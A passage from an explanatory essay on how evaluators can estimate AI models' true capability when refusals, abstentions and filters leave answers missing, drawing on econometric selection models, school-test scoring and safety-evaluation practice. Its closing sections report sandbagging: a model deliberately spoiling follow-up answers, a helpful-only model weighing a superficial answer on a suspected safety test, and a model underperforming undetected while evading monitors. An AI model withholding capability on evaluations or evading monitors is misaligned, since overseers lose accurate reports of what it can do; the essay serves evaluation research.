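A has never seen the answer key, and positivity holds because A answers this question 60% of the time. Weighting still gives 75%, because every attempt is at the same question and so no feature of the question is left to adjust for. More attempts would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. The proof therefore doesn't extend to a model that samples its reasoning and then decides whether to answer.

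The proof applies to a filter that reads only the request, because the filter acts before the model does any reasoning. It also applies if the model always responds to a question in the same way, but then each question has either a 0% or a 100% chance of an answer, so positivity fails. Setting a model to always pick the most likely next word doesn't guarantee identical responses, as Qu and colleagues note. The blanks that best fit the first condition often break positivity. A request filter may block a whole topic, while a model's own abstentions tend to leave some answers in every topic but depend on how each attempt went.

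An evaluator who can read the reasoning may be able to correct the estimate. In the example, A answers 90% of the attempts with sound reasoning and 30% of the others. Dividing the 45 right answers by 0.9 and the 15 wrong ones by 0.3 gives 50 of each, for the correct accuracy of 50%. The evaluator also needs the reasoning behind the unanswered attempts, and must be able to tell sound reasoning from unsound without seeing the final answer.

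Filters that read the reply are another exception. A filter might block a detailed, correct answer about a virus and let through a vague, wrong one. The remaining answers would make the model look less capable than it is, and weighting by question would not fix that either.

### Heckman's selection model

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a model that allows for an unrecorded link between answering and being right. Economists often use it to study wages, which they observe only for people with jobs. People who would earn little may be less likely to take a job, so the observed wages are not typical.

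*Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) describes the model's two equations. One predicts the outcome, such as a wage, and the other predicts whether anyone observes it. Each has an unseen part, and Heckman assumed that these parts follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation ρ. On a test, ρ would be positive if an AI model abstained when it was unsure, and negative if a filter blocked its best subjects. If ρ is zero, the answers are missing at random and weighting is enough.

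The average of the observed outcomes is then

predicted outcome + ρ × σ × λ

where σ is the spread of the unseen part of the outcome. The last term, λ, depends only on the chance of being observed. It is about 0.5 when that chance is 70% and about 1.75 when it is 10%, so the rarest answers need the largest correction. Heckman's procedure first estimates each case's chance of being observed, calculates λ from it, and then adds λ to the outcome equation as an extra variable. A related version for right-or-wrong outcomes fits both equations together.

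Model A's results don't contain enough information to estimate ρ. The two topics give four numbers, which are the share of questions answered (70% and 10%) and the share of answers that were right (84% and 52%). But there are five unknowns, which are each topic's difficulty, each topic's chance of an answer, and ρ. A wide range of values of ρ would therefore fit the results perfectly. *Estimation in a Generalization of Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (2018) notes that Heckman's model has no unique solution when all the recorded variables are binary, unless a further variable affects only whether the outcome is observed. With a continuous variable, such as question length, the model can produce an estimate from the shape of the bell curve alone. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) warns that such estimates can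 be poor, and proposes an alternative that needs neither normal errors nor the further variable.

On a model test, the ideal variable would change how many questions get an answer but have no effect on whether the answers are right. Suppose a provider lets the evaluator run Model A behind a strict filter and a lenient one, each on a random half of the question bank:

| Filter | Coverage | Answered-only accuracy | Right answers per 100 questions |
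|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 80% | 32 |
| Lenient | 70% | 68% | 47.6 |

If the lenient filter lets through everything the strict one does, 15.6 of the 30 extra answers per 100 questions are right, or 52%. The strict filter was therefore withholding answers to questions on which A is weaker. Fitting Heckman's model to these figures gives a ρ of about 0.62 and implies that A would get about 24% of the remaining 30 questions right, which would make its full-answer accuracy about 55%.

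The 52% comes from real answers, but the 24% depends on assuming a bell curve. Without that assumption, A's accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 78%. The comparison still shows the direction of the error. If accuracy had risen to 84% with the lenient filter, about 89% of the extra answers would have been right, and the evaluator would know that the strict filter was hiding strengths.

Economists have trouble finding such variables. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) describes one experiment that created one by randomly choosing how hard to pursue each participant for a follow-up. Another study used the number of calls it took to get a response. An evaluator could similarly vary how many times they repeat a refused request, though repetition won't help if a filter always blocks that request.

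Changing the harness can have a large effect on refusals, but it may also change the model's tools and so how well it does the task. Rewording the prompt can change refusals too, but it can also change the answer itself. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), the share of missing responses changed with the information and framing in the prompt, but the patterns differed from study to study, and two versions of Gemini showed no common pattern. Changing only the filter would be better. For instance, Anthropic retuned Fable 5's classifiers in August 2026, and comparing results from before and after would be useful if the underlying model stayed the same.

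*Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) adds a second requirement, that the variable must not change the link between being observed and the outcome. Two filters would fail this requirement if the strict one blocked the hardest questions and the lenient one blocked questions containing certain words, because ρ would then differ between them.

### Skipped questions in school tests

Educational testers have a different source of information, because thousands of pupils take the same questions. Item response theory uses all their results to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. In the simplest version, a pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. More elaborate versions also account for how well each question separates strong pupils from weak ones.

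Estimating the missing answers corrects for one problem with answered-only accuracy. If two pupils answer different questions, everyone else's results show whose questions were harder. But those results don't explain why a pupil left a question blank.

Testers therefore add a second trait, the pupil's tendency to answer, and estimate it together with ability. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) compares several ways of doing this. In the Holman–Glas model, the chance of an answer depends on the pupil's tendency to answer and on how often pupils skip that question. Ability and the tendency to answer can be correlated, so the model can account for pupils who skip a lot tending to be weaker. It still assumes that, among pupils with the same ability and tendency to answer, skipping a given question is unrelated to whether the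 answer would have been right.

The Mislevy–Wu model drops that assumption. It adds a parameter, δ, to the chance of an answer:

chance of an answer = Ψ(tendency to answer − how skippable the question is − δ × *X*)

*X* is 1 if the pupil would have got the question right and 0 otherwise. Ψ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with Ψ(0) equal to 50%. If δ is zero, this is the Holman–Glas model. If δ is −10, pupils who know the answer practically never skip, so every blank is a question the pupil would have got wrong, and scoring blanks as wrong is correct. Both common treatments are therefore special cases, and a tester can check which fits better.

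Refusals could make δ positive, because a model may withhold answers that would have been right. If we treat all of Model A's questions as one group, its δ would be about −2.2 in the abstention story and about +0.8 in the refusal story.

Robitzsch simulated 1,500 pupils taking a 20-question test to see how much a wrong assumption matters. When 10% of the answers were missing and all of those would have been wrong, the Holman–Glas model overstated average ability by 0.15 standard deviations. When the model's assumption was true, scoring blanks as wrong understated the average by 0.14, so neither method is a safe default.

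Other models include a specific reason for skipping. In *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018) assume that a pupil omits an answer only after failing to work it out and deciding not to guess. This describes abstentions well, but every refusal would also count as a sign of ignorance.

### How much country rankings move

The choice of method matters in the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares 15-year-olds across countries. According to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, PISA scored all missing answers as wrong until 2012. Since 2015 it has treated questions a pupil never reached as if they had not been on the test, but it still scores questions the pupil skipped as wrong.

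Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier argued in *Science* in 2021 that such scores mix up what pupils know with how they take tests. Freie Universität Berlin's *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021) explains that they used computer logs of the time spent on each question to separate accuracy, speed and the tendency to answer. Pupils in some countries work carefully and answer fewer questions, while those in others finish quickly and make more mistakes. The ranking of countries can change with the weight given to each of the three measures, so the researchers propose a composite score with explicit weights.

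Robitzsch called this a toy analysis of a few countries, and then analysed the 2018 mathematics results of 167,092 pupils in 45 countries. On average, 8.4% of the answers were missing. Across 11 ways of treating these blanks, a country's best and worst ranks differed by 2.4 places on average. Six countries kept the same rank throughout, while Ireland ranged from 15th to 23rd. Irish pupils left relatively few questions blank, so Ireland ranks higher when blanks count as wrong. Swedish pupils left more blank, and Sweden scored 492 points when blanks counted as wrong and 501 when the analysis ignored them.

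The results also favoured the Mislevy–Wu model, which fitted best in 44 of the 45 countries. In 35 of them, scoring blanks as wrong, which many testing experts advise against, fitted better than the Holman–Glas model. For questions where pupils write their own answer, Robitzsch found a typical δ of −2.61. If a pupil who would get such a question wrong has a 50% chance of answering it, a similar pupil who would get it right has a 93% chance. On multiple-choice questions, where anyone can guess, δ was only −0.48, which would lower the 93% to 62%.

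Pupils may also skip questions because they don't care about a test that doesn't affect their grades. Akyol, Krishna and Wang (*Taking PISA Seriously*, 2018) estimate that scoring skipped questions as zero biases most countries' scores sharply downward. The share of pupils they classed as not taking the test seriously ranged from 14% in Korea to 67% in Brazil, according to Education Week's *If Students Aren’t Trying on International Tests* (2018).

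Rankings can also depend on who takes the test. *Correcting Selection Bias in Standardized Test Comparisons* (2023) uses a selection model to account for 15-year-olds who have already left school, and finds that this changes the PISA rankings significantly. A mild assumption is enough to estimate a range for the corrected scores, but a single figure requires a stronger assumption about how scores relate to staying in school.

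Robitzsch also objects that countries can exploit any method that doesn't count blanks as wrong. Once they know the rule, they can tell their pupils to skip questions they can't answer, and the method will overstate those pupils' ability. Robitzsch therefore thinks that how well a statistical model fits the data should play only a minor part in choosing a scoring rule. AI developers could exploit such a method too, by training a model to abstain from questions it can't answer.

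### Item-response models of AI

Researchers have begun to apply item response theory to language models, with models in place of pupils. Qu and colleagues applied a fast new version to a mathematics benchmark with 140 models and to six other benchmarks with 2,211 models. Their method leaves missing answers out of the calculation, so it does not model why they are missing.

In their simulations, the method still ranked models accurately when they deleted all the wrong answers to randomly chosen questions. Each affected question then had only right answers left, which gave little information about which models were better, so the ranking depended mainly on the untouched questions. This result may not carry over to real refusals, because the simulated deletions followed the same rule for every model, while real refusals can fall mostly on one. On Eisner's logic puzzles, for example, a filter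 blocked nearly all of Fable 5.1's attempts and none of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

A joint model like Holman–Glas would treat each AI model's tendency to answer as a separate trait, and there is evidence that this tendency varies greatly between models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models the same multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36% and 49%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, abstentions rose by only five percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models.

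If the models had abstained mainly because they could tell they were about to be wrong, removing the right answer should have had a much larger effect. The result suggests that a blank from one of these models reflects its general caution more than the question, which would mean a δ closer to zero than to −10. But a model might fail to notice that the right option is gone and still be good at recognising ordinary questions it can't answer.

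Giving each model a single tendency to answer is probably too simple for refusals, because it implies that a model more willing than another to answer one question is more willing to answer all of them. In RefusalBench, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most openly harmful requests but few dual-use ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini seemed to do the opposite. A realistic version would need a separate tendency for each sensitive topic, and enough models that answered questions on that topic to estimate it.

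To estimate ability and the tendency to answer together, an evaluator also needs a record of which questions each model answered, skipped or got wrong. The table on Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page doesn't include this. It covers 23 models and 31 items, with 88% of the cells filled, but each cell holds a summary score for how reliably a model abstains.

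## Can evaluators collect the missing answers instead?

Weighting and selection models replace missing answers with estimates. Survey researchers can often do better by going back to some of the people who didn't reply and getting their answers. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed doing this with a random sample. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the original design, in which researchers post a questionnaire, wait for replies, and then send interviewers to a sample of the people who haven't replied.

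Each person in the follow-up represents several others. If the interviewers visit one in four of the people who didn't reply, each answer they collect counts four times. If everyone in the follow-up responds, combining their answers with the original replies gives an estimate free of non-response bias.

### Following up Model A

Suppose an evaluator picks 150 of Model A's 600 unanswered questions at random, obtains an answer to every one and finds that 75 are right. That suggests A would have got half of its blanks right, so

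full-answer accuracy = 0.32 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 62%

A different 150 questions might have given a slightly different result, so the margin of error is about four points. A's possible range therefore shrinks from 32–92% to about 58–66%. Even 30 questions with the same success rate would have given a margin of about ten points, just small enough to show that A is above the 50% safety threshold.

Weighting by topic gave 68%, which is outside the new range, because it assumed A would do equally well on the answered and unanswered questions within a topic. The follow-up shows that A was skipping questions it was worse at, even within a topic. Evaluators could not have learned this from the original answers because, as *Survey Estimation Under Informative Nonresponse with Follow-up* points out, data from the people who replied cannot show whether the rest are missing at random.

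Some follow-ups will also go unanswered. Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that all of them would be answered, but Neusy and colleagues call this unrealistic today and give more weight to the follow-up answers that do arrive. Suppose the evaluator gets only 120 of the 150 answers, and 60 are right. Counting each answer five times instead of four gives 62% again, but this assumes that the 30 remaining blanks resemble the 120 answers. Without that assumption, A would have got between 40% and 60% of the 150 right, which puts its full-answer accuracy between 56% and 68%, plus a margin for sampling. The follow-up still narrows the range from 60 points to 12.

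A small follow-up that gets nearly all its answers can be more useful than a large one that misses many. In simulations with business survey data, Neusy and colleagues found that the best sample size for a fixed budget was about the size at which interviewers could keep calling each business until they had a final result.

*A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two states with response rates of only 27% and 39%. The researchers already had about 53,000 replies, but they drew a random sample of 1,300 non-respondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from over 90% of them.

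Large surveys have also used the method to save money. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, explains that it lets an organisation concentrate its effort on fewer cases. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys*, report that the Canadian Social Survey has tried limiting its telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

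### Three ways to get an answer

An AI evaluator can't send an interviewer but can change the test conditions. The right change depends on why the model didn't answer, which is another reason to record a cause for every blank.

| Follow-up | Blanks it can fill | What the new answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Require an answer | Abstentions | How often the model is right when it has to commit itself |
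| Turn the provider's filters off | Provider blocks | The model as trained, including its own refusals |
| Test a helpful-only model | Refusals, and blocks if the filters are also off | What a modified version can do without the training to refuse |

*Requiring an answer* takes the least work. Zong and colleagues did this by asking for a best guess after every "I don't know", which showed that full-answer accuracy had barely changed. But some of the right answers will be lucky guesses. If Model A's questions have four options, it could get 75 of its 150 blanks right by knowing 50 answers and guessing blindly on the other 100, 25 of them correctly. Full-answer accuracy includes lucky guesses by definition, so 62% is still correct. But an evaluator who wants to know how many questions A can reliably answer should count only the third of the blanks it knew, not the half it got right.

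*Turning the filters off* lets evaluators get new answers from the same model. SecureBio had this kind of access to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic comes close to offering it as a product with its latest models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that training produces) and differ only in their safeguards. Someone with access to Mythos 5.1 could therefore follow up on many of the questions that Fable 5.1's filters block, but Anthropic gives that access only to vetted people and organisations.

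*Testing a helpful-only model* also removes most or all of the model's own refusals. It is the only one of the three that can show what a model would do if someone defeated all its safeguards, but the developer must build a different version of the model.

### Results before and after safeguards

An evaluator can distinguish a model's capabilities from its refusals by testing it both with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to report both results. If a model refuses dangerous requests that it couldn't have fulfilled anyway, it is safe even if its safeguards fail. If it could have fulfilled them, its safety depends on those safeguards, so its developer needs to protect them and keep the weights from being stolen.

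Bowen and colleagues found that few companies had reported both. OpenAI did so in detail for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't say how often that version refused, and it published no matching results for the released models. Google tested only the released versions of Gemini 1.5, and said that refusals had increased but not by how much. Meta gave a one-sentence summary for Llama 3.1 and didn't say which version it had tested. In a separate study, models that Meta described as having no guardrails kept refusing. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model, and Alibaba published only a cursory one for Qwen2.

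Bowen and colleagues then tried to show what reporting both results would reveal. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. To test the safeguards, they turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests.

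| Model | Accuracy on the mild questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy is the most a developer should accept, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before release, while o1 might be safe to offer as an online service as long as its weights are secure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would be acceptable even without their safeguards. Reaching these conclusions required testing both knowledge and refusals, because knowledge alone wouldn't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o and refusals alone wouldn't distinguish it from Gemini. The 60% limit is only an illustration, all four models are long out of date, and GPT-4o's compliance rate has a margin of error of about 16 points because it is based on 39 requests.

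The researchers trained helpful-only versions of five open Llama models, so they did have both versions of those. Refusal rates on the 39 requests fell from 46–84% to 3–21%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions changed by at most two points. This suggests that removing refusals need not damage a model's knowledge.

The evidence is weaker for the questions the original models had refused. Accuracy on the open-ended requests rose for only one of the five models, stayed the same for another and fell for the other three. Bowen and colleagues don't trust those scores, partly because some models had more right answers than their refusal rates should have allowed. So the helpful-only versions matched the originals only on questions the originals were willing to answer.

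One objection to reporting both results is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't do something dangerous even without safeguards, its refusal rate hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues reply that the developer will need working safeguards for its next, more capable model, and that testing them early shows whether they work. Testing only refusals is harder to defend than testing only capability, because it doesn't show what would happen if the safeguards failed.

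### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now say more about refusals, though neither consistently reports both results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers two levels of biological risk and treats refusals differently for each.

For the lower level, which concerns help for novices with known threats, OpenAI tested the version trained to refuse. It gives each score as it stood and again with every refusal counted as a right answer:

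| Test | Threshold | As run | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on biological knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjusted score is the upper bound from the worst-case method, and OpenAI describes it as conservative. On hands-on knowledge, Astra is below the threshold as run and above it after the adjustment. The gap between those two scores comes from just 16 of the test's 60 questions, and Astra would have needed to get ten of the 16 right to reach 80%. Putting those 16 questions to a helpful-only version would have been a very small follow-up, and could have replaced the range of 63% to 90% with a single score.

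An upper bound also rises whenever a model refuses more, even if its ability hasn't changed. OpenAI notes that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training rather than greater ability. The adjustment therefore guards against falsely low scores but is a poor way to track progress.

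For the higher level, which concerns helping experts develop new threats, OpenAI did use a helpful-only model, because it has trained its released models to refuse much of this work. It reports results for both versions on three new tests. At predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the released model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35 (threshold 0.60). At predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45 (threshold 0.75). At predicting how a virus that infects bacteria evolves, where lower is better, they scored 13.13 and 12.58 (threshold 9.40). Every result was well short of its threshold. The small, inconsistent differences between the versions suggest that refusals weren't the reason the released model scored low.

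Anthropic relies more on helpful-only models but makes it harder to see which version produced a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports the highest score on each automated test of biological risk from any version of the model, including a helpful-only one. This makes it unlikely that refusals hid much ability. But a reader can't see how much the safeguards lowered the score, and the highest of several noisy results tends to slightly overstate ability, though in a safety test that is better than understating it.

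Tests with human participants take longer, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. In one trial, biologists wrote a laboratory protocol containing 18 steps where a mistake would ruin the procedure. The 12 who used this version averaged 4.3 such mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers the snapshot comparable to the finished model because the two did similarly well on automated tests.

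The September card for Mythos 5.1 contradicts itself about which version of the model was tested. One passage says that all the risk evaluations used the final snapshot. A later one says that refusals had been lowering scores on the human-run tests and on automated tests about known weapons, so "several" of the scores come from an earlier helpful-only version. It doesn't say which ones. On one long virology task the model scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, so the choice of version could determine whether the score passes that threshold.

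Anthropic adds that even the helpful-only model occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. It doesn't expect this to change its conclusions, but it doesn't report a refusal rate. Bowen and colleagues found the same omission in Anthropic's earlier cards. OpenAI's results for both versions come closer to what Bowen and colleagues asked for, but only for the higher level of risk.

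### What a random follow-up can and cannot fix

Evaluators can avoid unrepresentative answers by drawing a random sample of the refused questions and getting an answer to each. Okonkwo and colleagues recovered answers to 104 of the 1,115 rare-disease cases that Fable 5 had refused, but couldn't generalise from them. If they had drawn the 104 cases at random and obtained every answer, they could have estimated the result for all 1,115 to within about ten percentage points. The evaluator should finish the original test before drawing the sample because, as Neusy and colleagues warn, late replies can make it hard to produce an unbiased estimate. Retrying refused questions during the follow-up would cause the same problem.

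The follow-up can mislead if it tests a different model. A helpful-only version has had different training and may come from an earlier snapshot, so its answers may differ from the original's. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5.1 tends to give over-optimistic plans and invented figures, and suspects that these faults are worse in the helpful-only version its experts used. An evaluator can check for such differences by also giving the modified model a random sample of the questions the original did answer. Model A got 80% of those right. If its helpful-only version got only 70%, it would probably also do worse than A on the questions A left blank, and the 62% estimate would be too low. But matching scores wouldn't prove that the two are equally good on the refused topics, as the Llama results show.

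Outside evaluators have a harder time getting access. Bowen and colleagues found that independent testers, including METR and the UK AI Safety Institute, had mostly worked with released models. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when Fable 5 launched, so a tester without special access could have learned very little about its biology capabilities. Some outside testers do get more access. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

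Developers reasonably worry about creating or sharing such versions, because a model that refuses nothing is dangerous if stolen. Bowen and colleagues recommend tight security and want companies to give government agencies access. A random follow-up requires less from the developer. The evaluator could draw 150 questions and have the developer run them on its own machines and return the full replies. The evaluator must draw the questions, because a developer who wanted a low score could pick the hardest ones. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to run the right model and return every reply.

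The method works worst when a model withholds answers on purpose. If the model can answer 90% of its blanks but spoils enough of the follow-up answers to score 50% on them, the evaluator will report 62% when the true figure is 86%. A larger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise. Removing a model's training to refuse may not remove its motive to withhold answers. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a helpful-only version suspected that a biology task was a safety test and considered giving a "superficial" answer but decided to make a more serious attempt. Anthropic generally saw no sandbagging that would have affected its results. But when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it found that the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected.

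A follow-up does make one kind of withholding easier to catch. The below-chance test fails when a model can leave questions blank, but it works once every question in the sample has an answer. Blind guessing on 150 four-option questions would get about 37 right, so if Model A got only 15, it would almost certainly be avoiding answers it knew. The test would not catch a model that deliberately held its score to 50%.
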